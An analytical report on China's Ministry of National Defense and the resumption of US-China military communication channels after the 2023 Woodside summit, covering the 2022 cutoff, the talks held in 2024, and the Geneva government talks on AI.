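# China's Ministry of National Defense and US–China military dialogue after the 2023 Woodside summit

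## What China cut off in 2022 and what Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside

China's Ministry of National Defense (the Ministry) handles the country's foreign military relations and speaks publicly for its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), but does not command them. The United States and China opened formal military ties in 1979, and since then one side or the other has often cut back contact to show displeasure. In August 2022 China cancelled three military channels after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims. On 15 November 2023 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, California, and agreed to reopen the military channels and start government talks on artificial intelligence (AI). Chinese sources call this summit the San Francisco meeting.

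### Who speaks and who commands

The Central Military Commission (the Commission), a Communist Party body that Xi chairs, commands the PLA. It oversees the Joint Staff Department and the theater commands, which are the regional headquarters that run operations. A US defense secretary is directly under the president in the chain of command and passes orders to regional commanders, but China's defense minister has no such power. The Washington Times (2023) said Wei Fenghe, minister until March 2023, was "widely viewed as a figurehead". That is probably too strong for a general who received foreign defense ministers and negotiated with them, but it is right that his power was limited.

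American officials therefore have to look for their counterparts in several places. The chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff has a fairly close match in the chief of the Commission's Joint Staff Department. General Liu Zhenli held that post and was also a member of the Commission, according to CGTN's *Chinese, U.S. senior military officials hold virtual meeting* (2023). The defense secretary's nearest equivalent in authority may be a vice chairman of the Commission, who outranks the minister. Russia's defense minister, Andrey Belousov, met Zhang Youxia, then a vice chairman, in Moscow in November 2025, according to *China Military Digest* (2025), published by the Indian defense institute IDSA. The Ministry still published the Chinese statement on that meeting.

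Talks with the Pentagon have followed a similar pattern. *China, US militaries to enhance dialogue, manage differences* (Zhang, 2020) reported that the Commission's Office for International Military Cooperation held a video conference with US defense officials on managing risk in October 2020, and that the Ministry's spokesman announced it. A Ministry statement is therefore good evidence of what the Chinese military wants people to know, but much weaker evidence of who made the decision.

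### The three channels

The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, not the Ministry of National Defense, announced the cutoff on 5 August 2022. *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022) lists eight measures, "canceling" three sets of military talks and "suspending" cooperation in five civilian areas, including counternarcotics and climate. Three days later, the Defense Ministry's spokesman, Senior Colonel Wu Qian, defended the measures as "fully reasonable, appropriate and moderate" (quoted in Jiang, 2022, *China's Defense Ministry defends cancellation of military talks*).

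The theater commander talks were first on the list. In these talks, the head of US Indo-Pacific Command, who runs American forces across the Pacific, speaks directly with the head of a PLA theater command. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2023) named the Eastern and Southern commands, which face Taiwan and the South China Sea, as the Chinese participants. The talks are meant to let officers whose ships and aircraft meet each other speak without going through their capitals. They have no fixed timetable, and in the more literal translation in the China Aerospace Studies Institute's *ITOW* (2022), China cancelled a "phone call".

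China probably didn't have much of a channel between theater commanders to cancel. In March 2023 Admiral John Aquilino, then the Indo-Pacific commander, said that his request to speak to the eastern or southern commander had been standing for more than a year and a half, which dates it to 2021. The Pentagon's annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2023), says that the PLA called off a planned conversation with the southern commander in July 2022, the month before Pelosi's visit.

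The Defense Policy Coordination Talks cover the whole military relationship. They began in 2006 and set the yearly program of exchanges, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military-to-Military Relations* (2021). The Pentagon describes them as annual and sends a deputy assistant secretary of defense, a middle-ranking policy official. Kuramitsu (2024) reported in *China, U.S. Restore Military Communications* that when the talks resumed in January 2024, the Chinese co-chair was a major general from the Commission's international cooperation office. That round was the seventeenth, according to Jiang's *China, US hold defense policy coordination talks* (2024).

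The maritime safety talks have the firmest legal basis because they rest on a signed text, usually known as the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. Defense Secretary William Cohen and Defense Minister Chi Haotian signed it in Beijing on 19 January 1998. Under the U.S. Department of Defense and Chinese Ministry of National Defense's *Agreement Between the Department of Defense of the United States of America* (1998), delegations meet once a year for two or three days, and the two countries take turns hosting. An admiral or general leads each delegation, which includes seagoing officers and officials from the defense and foreign ministries. The suggested agenda covers search and rescue, communication between ships when they meet, interpretation of the nautical rules of the road, and avoidance of accidents. Either side may also propose a special meeting on a particular concern.

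Under the agreement, details of the consultations stay between the parties and only an agreed summary may go to outsiders, so the public record of these talks is thin. A party that cannot take part in a meeting must also tell the other in writing. The Pentagon accused China of violating the agreement by cancelling the 2022 talks, but did not say which article. The accusation is open to dispute because China did not terminate the agreement, which either side can do on three months' notice, and the opening article commits the parties only to "encourage and facilitate, as appropriate" their consultations.

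### How much contact ended

China's announcement suspended only some military contacts, though press accounts often describe the break as total. The Associated Press' *China and U.S. appear to restart military talks despite disputes over Taiwan* (2023) reported that China had frozen "military exchanges", and Kuramitsu wrote that bilateral military contacts "broke down". Even the Pentagon's report states in one place that China suspended "military contacts and exchanges", but it also lists contacts that continued after the announcement. In September 2022, the Chinese defense attaché in Washington briefed a US official on Beijing's Taiwan white paper. That November, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin met Wei in Cambodia on the sidelines of a Southeast Asian defense meeting. The Ministry had declared a "positive and open attitude" to such exchanges beforehand, according to Jiang (2022), in *China,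 US ‘communicating and coordinating’ for Asean meeting*. In April 2023, the PLA asked for American help evacuating Chinese diplomats from Khartoum, and the Pentagon supplied evacuation routes. Officials from both defense ministries also attended a meeting of nuclear-weapon states in Cairo in June.

The PLA also refused calls between defense chiefs and between top generals, although these were not among the three items China had announced it was cancelling. It turned down one request of each kind in August 2022 and another for a call between the top generals in December. By June 2023 it had declined two more calls from Austin and ignored requests to three theater commanders. It also declined to convene a working group on crisis communication that the two militaries had set up in 2020.

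China's formal cancellation came in August 2022, and the 2021 date sometimes given for the break seems to come from a US count of refused meetings. In May 2023 a senior defense official told CBS News and other reporters that "since 2021" China had turned down or not answered more than a dozen requests for meetings between senior leaders and nearly ten for working-level meetings. Contact had in fact declined by 2021. *Why the U.S. and Chinese Militaries Aren't Talking Much Anymore* (Haenle, 2021) described sparse high-level contact a year before Pelosi's trip. But the two sides still held maritime safety talks in December 2021, according to VOV, and Austin spoke to Wei by phone in April 2022 and met him in Singapore that June.

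### The balloon and the sanctions on Li Shangfu

On 4 February 2023 the US military shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina. Washington considered it a surveillance craft, while China said it was a civilian airship that had drifted off course. Austin asked to speak to Wei immediately after the shooting-down, but China refused. Pentagon spokesman Brigadier General Pat Ryder made the refusal public on 7 February and said that lines between the militaries were "particularly important in moments like this" (Inside Defense, *China declines U.S. request for defense chiefs to speak after balloon incident*). Two days later, Ministry spokesman Tan Kefei said China had refused because the shooting-down "did not create the due atmosphere" for dialogue (Mo 2023, *China rejects US call for phone talks*).

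General Li Shangfu succeeded Wei the following month, which added a second dispute. In 2018 Washington had sanctioned Li and the PLA procurement department he then headed for buying Russian weapons. Austin proposed a meeting at the June 2023 Shangri-La Dialogue, a defense conference in Singapore, but China declined. It had earlier demanded that Washington lift the sanctions first, Bloomberg reported. The Pentagon replied that the sanctions did not stop Austin from doing official business with Li. That settled the legal question, but China's objection was evidently about standing, since its minister would have been meeting a government that had blacklisted him. In Singapore the two men shook hands and spoke briefly at dinner, and Austin then complained in a speech that China would not "engage more seriously" on crisis management, according to DW's *US defense chief slams China over rejected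 military talks*.

At the end of August 2023 Wu insisted that military communication "has not stopped", citing a meeting between Chinese and American officers at a conference in Fiji that month. He listed the sanctions on Li as one of several obstacles to further communication, along with US military aid to Taiwan, American ships and aircraft in the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea, and reconnaissance close to the Chinese coast. The South China Morning Post's *China spells out ‘obstacles’ to resuming high-level military talks with the US* also quoted him as saying that Washington "should mind its own business if it wants to manage risks".

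This reflects a disagreement about what military contact is for. After the Singapore refusal, Ryder said that open lines serve "to ensure that competition does not veer into conflict" (VOA, 2023). On that view, the worse relations get, the more the two sides need to talk. The Ministry held that the American activity created the danger, and that talking as usual would let it continue without consequences. In its report, the Pentagon describes this as using communication to punish or reward. That description is fair, but the United States has done the same. It suspended military ties after the Tiananmen crackdown in 1989, and in 2018 it withdrew China's invitation to a large naval exercise over Chinese conduct in the South China Sea.

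China removed Li as minister on 24 October 2023 without explanation. Six days later, Wu chatted briefly with a visiting Pentagon official at a forum in Beijing and called for a "favorable atmosphere", according to *PLA spokesman urges US to build 'favorable atmosphere' for both militaries* (Zhao, 2023). Li's removal eliminated one obstacle on the Ministry's list, but a presidential summit was also two weeks away, so it is hard to tell how much his departure contributed to the thaw.

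### The two accounts of Woodside

Each government published a readout, or summary, of the summit. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) list the same channels to be restored, but the surrounding wording differs.

| Commitment | White House | Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
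|---|---|---|
| High-level military communication, Defense Policy Coordination Talks, maritime safety talks | The leaders "welcomed the resumption" | The leaders agreed to resume them "on the basis of equality and respect" |
| Theater commander calls | Both sides "are also resuming" them | The leaders agreed "to conduct" them |
| AI | Government talks to "address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve AI safety" | "China-U.S. government talks on AI", with no stated purpose |

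High-level military communication was not among the three items announced in August 2022, so its inclusion here amounts to an admission that the freeze had spread beyond them. The Chinese verb is more accurate for theater commander calls, given how long Aquilino had waited for a first conversation. A month later, the Joint Chiefs also wrote of "opening" that line.

The promise of AI talks was vaguer than the promise of military talks. The military channels had names and, in two cases, a history of regular meetings. For AI, neither government gave a date, a level of seniority or a lead agency, and neither mentioned weapons or military uses. They also didn't tie the AI talks to the military channels. The White House covered the two in separate paragraphs, and the Chinese text listed AI beside a working group on counternarcotics. Washington wanted to talk about risk, while Xi presented AI mainly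 as a field for cooperation, like climate change, and complained in the same meeting about US export controls. This difference remained when the delegations met in Geneva in May 2024.

### The Ministry's statement of 30 November 2023

At the Ministry's monthly press conference two weeks after the summit, Wu repeated the Chinese readout almost word for word, including its list of channels. *China, US military talks reopening* (Jiang, 2023) reported him saying that the two defense departments were "maintaining communication and coordination" and would release information "in due course". According to Choi's *China confirms it is working with US to restore military communication channels*, this was the first time the Ministry had confirmed any work on restoring the channels. Wu gave no dates, though the first senior call came only three weeks later.

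Wu emphasized "equality and respect", which he called the basic premise for developing military ties, but he did not say what would satisfy it. The best available guide is the August list of obstacles, and little on it had changed apart from the replacement of the defense minister. In the same briefing, Wu accused the United States of inciting the Philippines in the South China Sea. Because the condition was undefined, China could resume talks without having won any concession on Taiwan or reconnaissance, and could later stop them again by declaring the condition unmet.

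A reporter also asked Wu about press reports that the two countries might agree to limit unsupervised military uses of AI. In the Chinese Ministry of National Defense's transcript, *国防部:共同规范发展人工智能军事应用* (2023), whose title calls for jointly regulating military AI, Wu cites Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative and China's position papers at the United Nations. He urges "all countries, especially major countries" to be prudent with military AI and says that weapon systems must stay under human control. He offers to cooperate with "different parties" but neither confirms nor denies the reported deal. He does not mention the AI talks that Biden and Xi had just agreed to hold, or any role for the Ministry in them.

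## How the military channels resumed, December 2023 to November 2024

General Charles Q. Brown, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke by video with General Liu Zhenli on 21 December 2023, five weeks after the Woodside summit. By September 2024 the two militaries had used every channel that Biden and Xi had named at the summit, the last of them a call between theater commanders.

### The generals' call and the Washington talks

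Brown used the call to press for the rest of the Woodside list, including direct lines to the PLA's eastern and southern commanders. The Joint Chiefs of Staff summed up the rest of the conversation as "global and regional security issues". According to the Ministry's account, reported in *China and US military generals hold talks* (Zhao, 2023), Liu told Brown that sound military ties required the United States to have a "correct understanding of China". He called Taiwan an internal affair and asked Washington to be careful in the South China Sea. The American readout mentions neither place. A week later, Ministry spokesman Wu Qian said the call had produced "positive and constructive outcomes", Kuramitsu reported, but in the same briefing he accused the United States of a Cold War mentality.

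The two sides then held the Defense Policy Coordination Talks at the Pentagon on 8 and 9 January 2024, the first since September 2021. Michael Chase, the deputy assistant secretary of defense responsible for China, Taiwan and Mongolia, met Major General Song Yanchao of the Commission's international cooperation office. A US official said these talks usually begin with the details of planned exchanges and then turn to policy disputes (Breaking Defense, *'Important step': US, China resume military-to-military policy talks after comms freeze*, 2024).

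According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Readout of 2024 U.S.-PRC Defense Policy Coordination Talks* (2024), Chase said that American forces would keep flying and sailing wherever international law allowed. He objected to Chinese harassment of Philippine vessels, raised Russia's war in Ukraine and North Korea's provocations, and restated the US "one China policy". The Ministry's text, reprinted in CRNTT's *國防部:中美舉行第17次國防部工作會晤* (2024), does not mention Ukraine or North Korea. It consists mostly of demands that the United States stop arming Taiwan, reduce its military presence in the South China Sea, and "strictly discipline" its troops.

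The two sides disagreed about why encounters at sea and in the air were dangerous. Chase treated safety as depending on how pilots and captains behave when they meet. The Chinese delegation told the Americans to recognize the "root cause", evidently meaning that US forces were operating near China at all.

### Hawaii and Singapore

The same disagreement continued at the maritime safety talks in Honolulu on 3 and 4 April. The two sides had last held these talks in December 2021, by video, and had not met for them in person since 2019, according to the Taipei Times (2024). An army colonel, Ian Francis, led the American delegation to the talks, a working group under the 1998 agreement. The officers reviewed specific incidents from recent years and went over the Rules of Behavior, a memorandum on how the two countries' ships and aircraft should act when they meet. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2024)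 quoted Francis as "encouraged that the PLA is honoring its commitments", which recalled the cancellation of the 2022 round.

According to *China and US hold military maritime meeting* (Jiang, 2024), the Ministry also called the exchanges "candid and constructive". But it added that the safety of ships and aircraft was closely linked to national security, and that China opposed threats to its sovereignty under the guise of freedom of navigation. So the two governments agreed on what they had discussed, including the Rules of Behavior, but disagreed on whether the American patrols should take place.

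On 16 April, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin spoke by video with Admiral Dong Jun, Li Shangfu's successor as defense minister. Austin had not held a full conversation with a Chinese defense minister since November 2022. CGTN (2024) said the call took place at Austin's request, which presented the Pentagon as the side that wanted to talk. It also reported that Dong called the military field key to preventing major crises.

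The U.S. Department of Defense's *Readout of Secretary of Defense Lloyd J. Austin III's Call* (2024) reports that Austin reaffirmed that the theater commanders would start speaking by phone. The account published by China's State Council omits this. In that account, Dong calls the South China Sea generally stable and says that China will not compromise on Taiwan. Nine days later, Wu said the call had achieved "positive and practical outcomes", without naming any, and described it as an important step in carrying out what the presidents had agreed (China's Ministry of National Defense, 2024).

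In May the director of the Commission's international cooperation office held a video talk with a US assistant secretary of defense. Then, on 31 May, Austin and Dong met in Singapore at the Shangri-La Dialogue, where Li had refused a meeting the year before. Wu said they talked for 75 minutes, slightly longer than planned.

The meeting took place after Taiwan's new president, Lai Ching-te, took office on 20 May and the PLA responded with a large exercise around the island. Austin said that Beijing should not use a routine democratic transition as a pretext for coercion, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Readout of Secretary of Defense Lloyd J. Austin III's Meeting*. Dong complained that Washington had congratulated Lai and sent a delegation to the inauguration. He also objected to a mid-range missile system that the United States had deployed to the Philippines during exercises,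 which the American readout does not mention.

They also described future contacts differently. The Pentagon said that commander calls would begin "in the coming months" and that the two militaries planned to convene a working group on crisis communication by the end of the year. According to Global Times' *Chinese, US defense chiefs hold first in-person meeting since 2022* (2024), Wu, when asked about the commander calls, said only that the departments concerned were still consulting.

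### The theater commander call

The answer came three months later from a level above the Ministry, when Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, met General Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Commission, in Beijing on 29 August. The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting with Vice Chairman* (2024) reported that both men recognized progress in military communication. They also planned a theater commander call "in the near future", according to the White House statement quoted in BenarNews' *US, China rebuild military-to-military contacts, as Beijing warns about Taiwan* (2024). The Ministry's account emphasized Zhang's demands that Washington end "military collusion" with Taiwan and stop arming it. Zhang outranked Dong and sat on the body that commands the PLA, so the decision was more likely made at his meeting with Sullivan than at any of the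 Ministry's talks, although neither government has said who made it.

Less than two weeks later, Admiral Samuel Paparo, who had succeeded Aquilino at Indo-Pacific Command, spoke by video with General Wu Yanan, head of the PLA's Southern Theater Command. The American command dated the call 9 September, but it was already the morning of 10 September in China. Aquilino had first asked for such a conversation about three years earlier.

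U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2024) published five paragraphs on the call. The Ministry published a statement that Jiang (2024) called "brief" in *Chinese, US theater commanders hold video call*. AFP also quoted the statement in *China, US senior military leaders hold video call* (2024).

| | U.S. Indo-Pacific Command | The Ministry, as quoted by Jiang and AFP |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for the call | The Biden–Xi meeting of November 2023 | The same meeting |
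| Purpose | To "clarify intent" and reduce the risk of miscalculation | Not stated |
| Subjects | Unsafe PLA encounters with US allies; Chinese tactics in the South China Sea "and beyond" | "Issues of common concern" |
| Criticism of the other side | Paparo urged the PLA to reconsider "dangerous, coercive, and potentially escalatory tactics" | None |
| Tone | "Constructive and respectful" | "In-depth" |
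| Further calls | Paparo hoped for many more, including with other theater commanders | Not mentioned |

The American command presented the call as a safety measure between professionals, but also said that Paparo had used it to rebuke the PLA over its treatment of US allies. The command reported nothing that Wu Yanan said. The Ministry stressed only that the call carried out the presidents' agreement.

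That brevity was unusual, since the Ministry had set out its complaints about Taiwan and the South China Sea at length after the Brown–Liu call and the January policy talks. It may have wanted to keep a field commander out of public arguments over policy, or to draw little attention to a call that Washington had sought for years. When AFP asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry what the commanders had discussed, its spokeswoman referred the question to the Defense Ministry, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 10, 2024* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024).

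The reply to Paparo's criticism came through the press instead. In Global Times' *Theater commanders of Chinese, US militaries hold talks* (2024), the military expert Zhang Junshe accused Washington of using "false narratives" and blamed the Philippines for the tension. The newspaper also said that all four mechanisms agreed at Woodside had resumed. They had, but Brown had asked for lines to both the southern commander and the eastern commander, whose command faces Taiwan. When Chase listed the year's senior contacts in December, he mentioned only the southern commander.

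Chase soon attended the Xiangshan Forum, a defense conference in Beijing. The Pentagon had sent a more junior official in 2023, according to The Diplomat's *The Resumption of China-US Military Dialogue and the Limits of the Thaw*. Chase then led the American side in a second round of policy talks in Beijing, which ended on 15 September. The U.S. Department of Defense (2024) reported that he criticized China's actions against Philippine vessels and its support for Russia's defense industry, and raised North Korea and Taiwan. On the day the talks ended, a Philippine coast guard ship left Sabina Shoal, a disputed reef where Chinese vessels had blocked its supplies. A US defense official told reporters that Washington was watching closely, according to ABC News' *US-China military leaders hold routine talks to discuss South China Sea tensions*.

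Wu Yanan then traveled to Hawaii for a conference of Indo-Pacific defense chiefs from 18 to 20 September and met Paparo in person. The Ministry said afterwards that they had held a "candid and in-depth exchange of views" focused on carrying out the presidents' consensus. Indo-Pacific Command again emphasized the need to reduce the risk of miscalculation, according to Wong's *PLA sends South China Sea commander to US for first time*. Wu Yanan also met representatives of other countries, including the Philippines.

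The two militaries also held the second round of their crisis communication working group sometime in 2024. Chase disclosed this in December at an event held by CSIS, a Washington think tank, according to the transcript, *A Discussion on the Defense Department's 2024 China Military Power Report* (2024). He said officials had also held working-level discussions on translation and terminology, so that neither side would misread the other's strategy documents.

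### The refusal in Laos

In November 2024, Austin offered to meet Dong again at a gathering of Asian defense ministers in Vientiane, Laos, but Dong declined. A senior American official said China had cited US arms sales to Taiwan as the reason (Robertson 2024, *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*). In late October, Washington had approved the sale of air defense systems worth up to $1.16 billion and radars worth up to $828 million.

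Austin called the decision "unfortunate" and said the region wanted to see the two countries talk, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *China declines meeting with Lloyd Austin over US arms sale to Taiwan*. Wu Qian replied on 21 November that the responsibility lay "entirely with the US side". He said the United States could not damage China's core interests over Taiwan and then deal with the Chinese military "as if nothing has happened", according to *US responsible for failure of defense ministers' meeting at ADMM-Plus* (2024), published by China's Ministry of National Defense. He called on Washington to correct its mistake at once and create "favorable conditions" for high-level exchanges.

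The American official doubted that arms sales were the true reason, noting that China had earlier blamed Pelosi's visit, the balloon and the sanctions on Li. But Pelosi's visit and the arms sales both concern Taiwan, so China's explanations were more consistent than the official suggested. Still, arms sales alone can't explain the timing. The State Department approved two packages of military electronics for Taiwan in December 2023 and February 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (2024), and Dong still spoke to Austin in April and met him in May. The October sales were large and recent. Donald Trump had also just won the US election, so Dong would have been meeting a defense secretary with two months left in office.

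The refusal was narrow. Days before the refusal became public, Xi met Biden in Peru, where Biden said leaders were talking regularly about military matters "at multiple levels". The Pentagon official could not tell whether a wider pause was coming.

### Whether the channels prevent crises

Austin had stated the American position in Singapore: "dialogue is not a reward, it is a necessity" (Radio Free Asia, *US defense chief seeks to reassure Asia-Pacific partners*, 2024). Ely Ratner, then the assistant secretary of defense for the region, defended that position in December. He doubted that military talks would change Chinese strategy or behavior, but said that Washington sometimes needs to explain an action before taking it, or to warn the PLA against one. Chase gave the example of a cyber operation. If Beijing misjudges how the United States would respond, a direct warning might deter the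 operation or at least prevent a misunderstanding.

Dong told Austin in April that military contact could prevent crises, but the Ministry still argued, as it had in 2023, that American conduct caused them. Chinese experts told Global Times in September that the United States should not expect to manage differences through talks while inciting its allies.

Unsafe intercepts, in which one aircraft flies dangerously close to another, are the best available test of the resumed channels. The Pentagon recorded more than 180 coercive and risky intercepts of US aircraft between 2021 and 2023, more than in the previous decade, according to Clark's *U.S., Chinese military officials resume talks on operational safety*. The number fell from late 2023, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *2024 China Military Power Report* (2024), though the Pentagon's summary gives no figure for the reduction.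 Robertson wrote that the intercepts had stopped, but the report supports only a reduction.

The fall in risky intercepts began too early for the channels to have caused it. CNN's *US and Chinese military officials met in Hawaii to discuss operational safety* (2024) noted that US officials were already describing an improvement in January 2024, three months before the maritime safety talks and eight months before the commander call. Ratner credited the Pentagon's decision to publicize the intercepts and "very senior level diplomacy". The simplest reading is that China's leaders decided to stabilize relations around the time of Woodside, and that safer flying and renewed talks both followed. The channels may then have helped sustain the improvement, as a US military official hoped in April.

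The decline in intercepts also weakens the Ministry's account of their cause. Chase and Austin said repeatedly in 2024 that American forces would keep operating near China, and the intercepts still fell. The PLA could evidently make encounters safer without a US withdrawal. Cao Yanzhong, a researcher at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, conceded something similar when he told Global Times that high-level meetings can restrain frontline forces. American allies benefited much less. Ratner described "really intensive coercion" against them, especially the Philippines.

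The talks did not visibly restrain the PLA around Taiwan. In mid-October, less than a month after Wu Yanan's visit to Hawaii, the PLA held another large exercise, Joint Sword-2024B, despite American warnings. In December it sent out a naval force that a reporter at the CSIS event described as involving three theater commands, and Beijing said little about it. Chase replied that if the PLA wanted others to understand such operations, it would have to explain them, publicly or to the Pentagon. Taiwan's Ministry of National Defense (2024) accused the PLA of using military talks to create a "false impression of peaceful dialogue" while it intimidated its neighbors. The Pentagon had not promised that talks would end the exercises, but it did want them to clarify intentions, and they had done little to clarify China's intentions about Taiwan. Ratner said that China explicitly refused to discuss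 its nuclear build-up, and that talks on space and cyber risks fell short of what was needed.

The Ministry applied its condition selectively. Dong met Austin eleven days after Lai's inauguration, despite China's recent complaints about it. In July Beijing made further nuclear arms control talks depend on US arms sales to Taiwan, yet the military channels kept expanding for another two months. Chase noticed that China was less likely to cancel working-level talks than meetings between senior leaders, which attract more attention and so send a stronger political signal. If China aimed to change American policy, it failed in 2024, because the arms sales continued.

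No incident in 2024 showed whether these channels would work in an emergency. The last test came in February 2023, when China refused Austin's call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. After China declined a meeting between the defense chiefs in Laos in November 2024, their channel looked the most likely to close again in a dispute over Taiwan. The PLA commander responsible for the forces facing the island had not yet joined a call.

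## The Geneva AI talks of May 2024 and the Ministry's part in them

At Woodside, the two governments also promised to hold talks on AI. Diplomats and technology officials from both countries met in Geneva six months later, on 14 May 2024, four weeks after Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin's first call with Defense Minister Dong Jun. Neither government listed a defense ministry among the participants.

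### Expectations before Woodside

Some reporters had expected much more than talks. *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons*, by Patrick, Magnier and Wang, cited two unnamed sources who said the presidents would renounce AI in autonomous weapons, such as drones, and in the control of nuclear warheads. Semafor's *U.S. and China will likely set up a channel for talks* was closer to the result and cited the newsletter writer Bill Bishop, who thought Beijing wanted an AI working group "to complain about tech controls".

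Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI ‘risk and safety’ talks with China* (2023) found no sign that either government would accept a binding limit on AI, and noted that a US president arguably cannot commit to one without Congress. A promise to keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons looked easier. Joe Wang, a former State Department and National Security Council official, told the outlet that "even the craziest dictator can probably agree" to that.

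In February 2023 the United States published a voluntary set of norms, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which included a commitment to human control over nuclear decisions. American officials removed that commitment in the autumn because they feared it would discourage other states from endorsing the rest. China did not endorse the declaration. At Woodside, Biden and Xi agreed only to hold talks on AI.

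### The meeting

The two governments announced the Geneva talks on 13 May and described them differently. The White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) limited the subject to how each government understands and handles the risks of advanced AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) listed technological risks, global governance and "other issues of respective concern", which could include complaints.

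American officials told reporters to expect no "particular deliverables", according to NY1's *U.S., China to hold meeting on artificial intelligence* (2024). One of them described the talks as a way "to reduce the risk of miscalculation and unintended conflict", much as the Pentagon justified its own channels. An official also ruled out joint research and said US technology controls were "not up for negotiation", according to CNBC Africa's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*. The Chinese delegation nonetheless pressed for looser limits on technology transfers and proposed joint research projects, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024).

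The Chinese account identifies the three chairs. It first appeared on a WeChat blog run by the Foreign Ministry's North America department, and the newsletter Geopolitechs reproduced it. The White House listed both delegations in a second statement on 15 May.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Chairs | Tarun Chhabra, National Security Council; Seth Center, State Department | Yang Tao, Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
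| Bodies represented | White House; Department of State; Department of Commerce | Ministry of Foreign Affairs; Ministry of Science and Technology; National Development and Reform Commission (the planning agency); Cyberspace Administration (the internet regulator); Ministry of Industry and Information Technology; the Communist Party's Office of the Central Foreign Affairs Commission |

The two sides issued no joint text, and each published its own complaint but not the other's. The Americans "raised concerns over the misuse of AI, including by the PRC". Keaten and Chan (2024) noted in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* that Watson did not explain what kind of misuse she meant. Their article mentions Chinese surveillance and American lawmakers' worries about faked political videos. The US concerns probably included military use too, since a US official had complained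 before the meeting that China's use of AI in its "civilian, military and national security sectors" often undermined the security of the United States and its allies.

CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) reports that the Chinese delegation protested against American "restrictions and repression", in the official English wording, evidently meaning export controls on advanced chips. China also wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI. The two accounts agree on little more than that AI carries risks and that the talks followed from Woodside.

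### What the delegation lists show

Both governments treated the Geneva talks as a matter for diplomats and technology officials. The Chinese and American accounts name the same bodies, except that the Chinese one lists the National Security Council where the American one lists the "White House". A formal delegation from either defense ministry is very unlikely, because two governments that agreed on so little else would hardly have hidden the same participant.

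The lists are weaker evidence about which individuals attended and who helped prepare. They name institutions, not everyone in the room, and the White House introduced the Chinese bodies with the word "including", so its list may be incomplete. The Pentagon could have helped write the American position, and the PLA the Chinese one, without sending anyone. The Central Military Commission, which would be as relevant here as the Ministry, is not on the list either.

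The lists also do not show that the delegations avoided military subjects. On 2 May, Paul Dean of the State Department called the American commitment to human control of nuclear weapons "an extremely important norm", and Washington was urging China and Russia to match it. However, *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* (Liang and Kuramitsu, 2024) reports that on 13 May a US spokesperson would not confirm that nuclear command would be a priority in Geneva. China was then declining a second round of nuclear arms control talks, so Geneva was one of the few places where American diplomats could have raised the matter, but neither government has said whether they did.

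### The Ministry's statements on AI

At its press conference of 30 November 2023, the Ministry treated the Woodside promises on military channels and AI separately. Wu Qian linked the military channels to the consensus of the two heads of state, as CGTN's *China willing to promote sound development of ties between Chinese, U.S. militaries* (2023) reported, but he did not cite that consensus in his answer on military AI. He could easily have done so if the Ministry had regarded AI as part of its renewed dialogue with the Pentagon.

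The Chinese Ministry of National Defense published the transcript in Chinese and English, and the versions differ slightly. In the Chinese version, Wu opposes using an advantage in AI to endanger other countries' "sovereignty and territorial security", while the English version has only "sovereignty". In *China's Defense Ministry calls for 'prudent and responsible' approach to AI*, Jiang (2023) reported a demand for "absolute human control" over weapons, while the Chinese wording is that weapons should "always" be under human control. Neither version of the transcript mentions nuclear weapons.

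Agreeing to human control of weapons also commits China to less than it seems to. As Breaking Defense pointed out, Beijing tends to count a weapon as autonomous only if it has no human oversight and nobody can shut it off. Few militaries would want to build such a weapon.

Wu called for a "prudent and responsible" attitude, although Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment had told Breaking Defense two weeks earlier that China often resists "responsible" practices because it finds the word politically charged. China's *中国根据联大第 79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*, a submission to the United Nations on military AI, traces the phrase to Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023. China probably objected to American norms more than to the word itself.

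No comment by the Ministry on the Geneva talks has turned up in these places:

- Wu's answers on AI and on US military ties at the press conference of 30 November 2023, in Chinese and English for AI;
- the full English transcripts of the press conferences of 25 April and 28 November 2024;
- a CGTN report on the press conference of 30 May 2024;
- official summaries of Dong Jun's speech in Singapore on 2 June 2024.

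A comment from the Ministry could still exist in the full transcripts for December 2023 to March 2024, or in those for May and June 2024. The May and June transcripts matter most because they followed the meeting, but searches did not find them. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that the Ministry was silent.

Three weeks before Geneva, reporters asked Wu about subjects as varied as Australian strategy and the film *Oppenheimer*, but not about AI, according to the Ministry's *Regular Press Conference of the Ministry of National Defense on April 25* (2024). The closest he came to the subject was mentioning a naval symposium in Qingdao, where delegates had discussed setting up a research group on unmanned systems, with China as coordinator. CGTN's *'Taiwan independence' means war, says Defense Ministry spokesperson* (2024), on the first press conference after Geneva, covers only Taiwan,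 so it gives little indication of what else Wu discussed that day.

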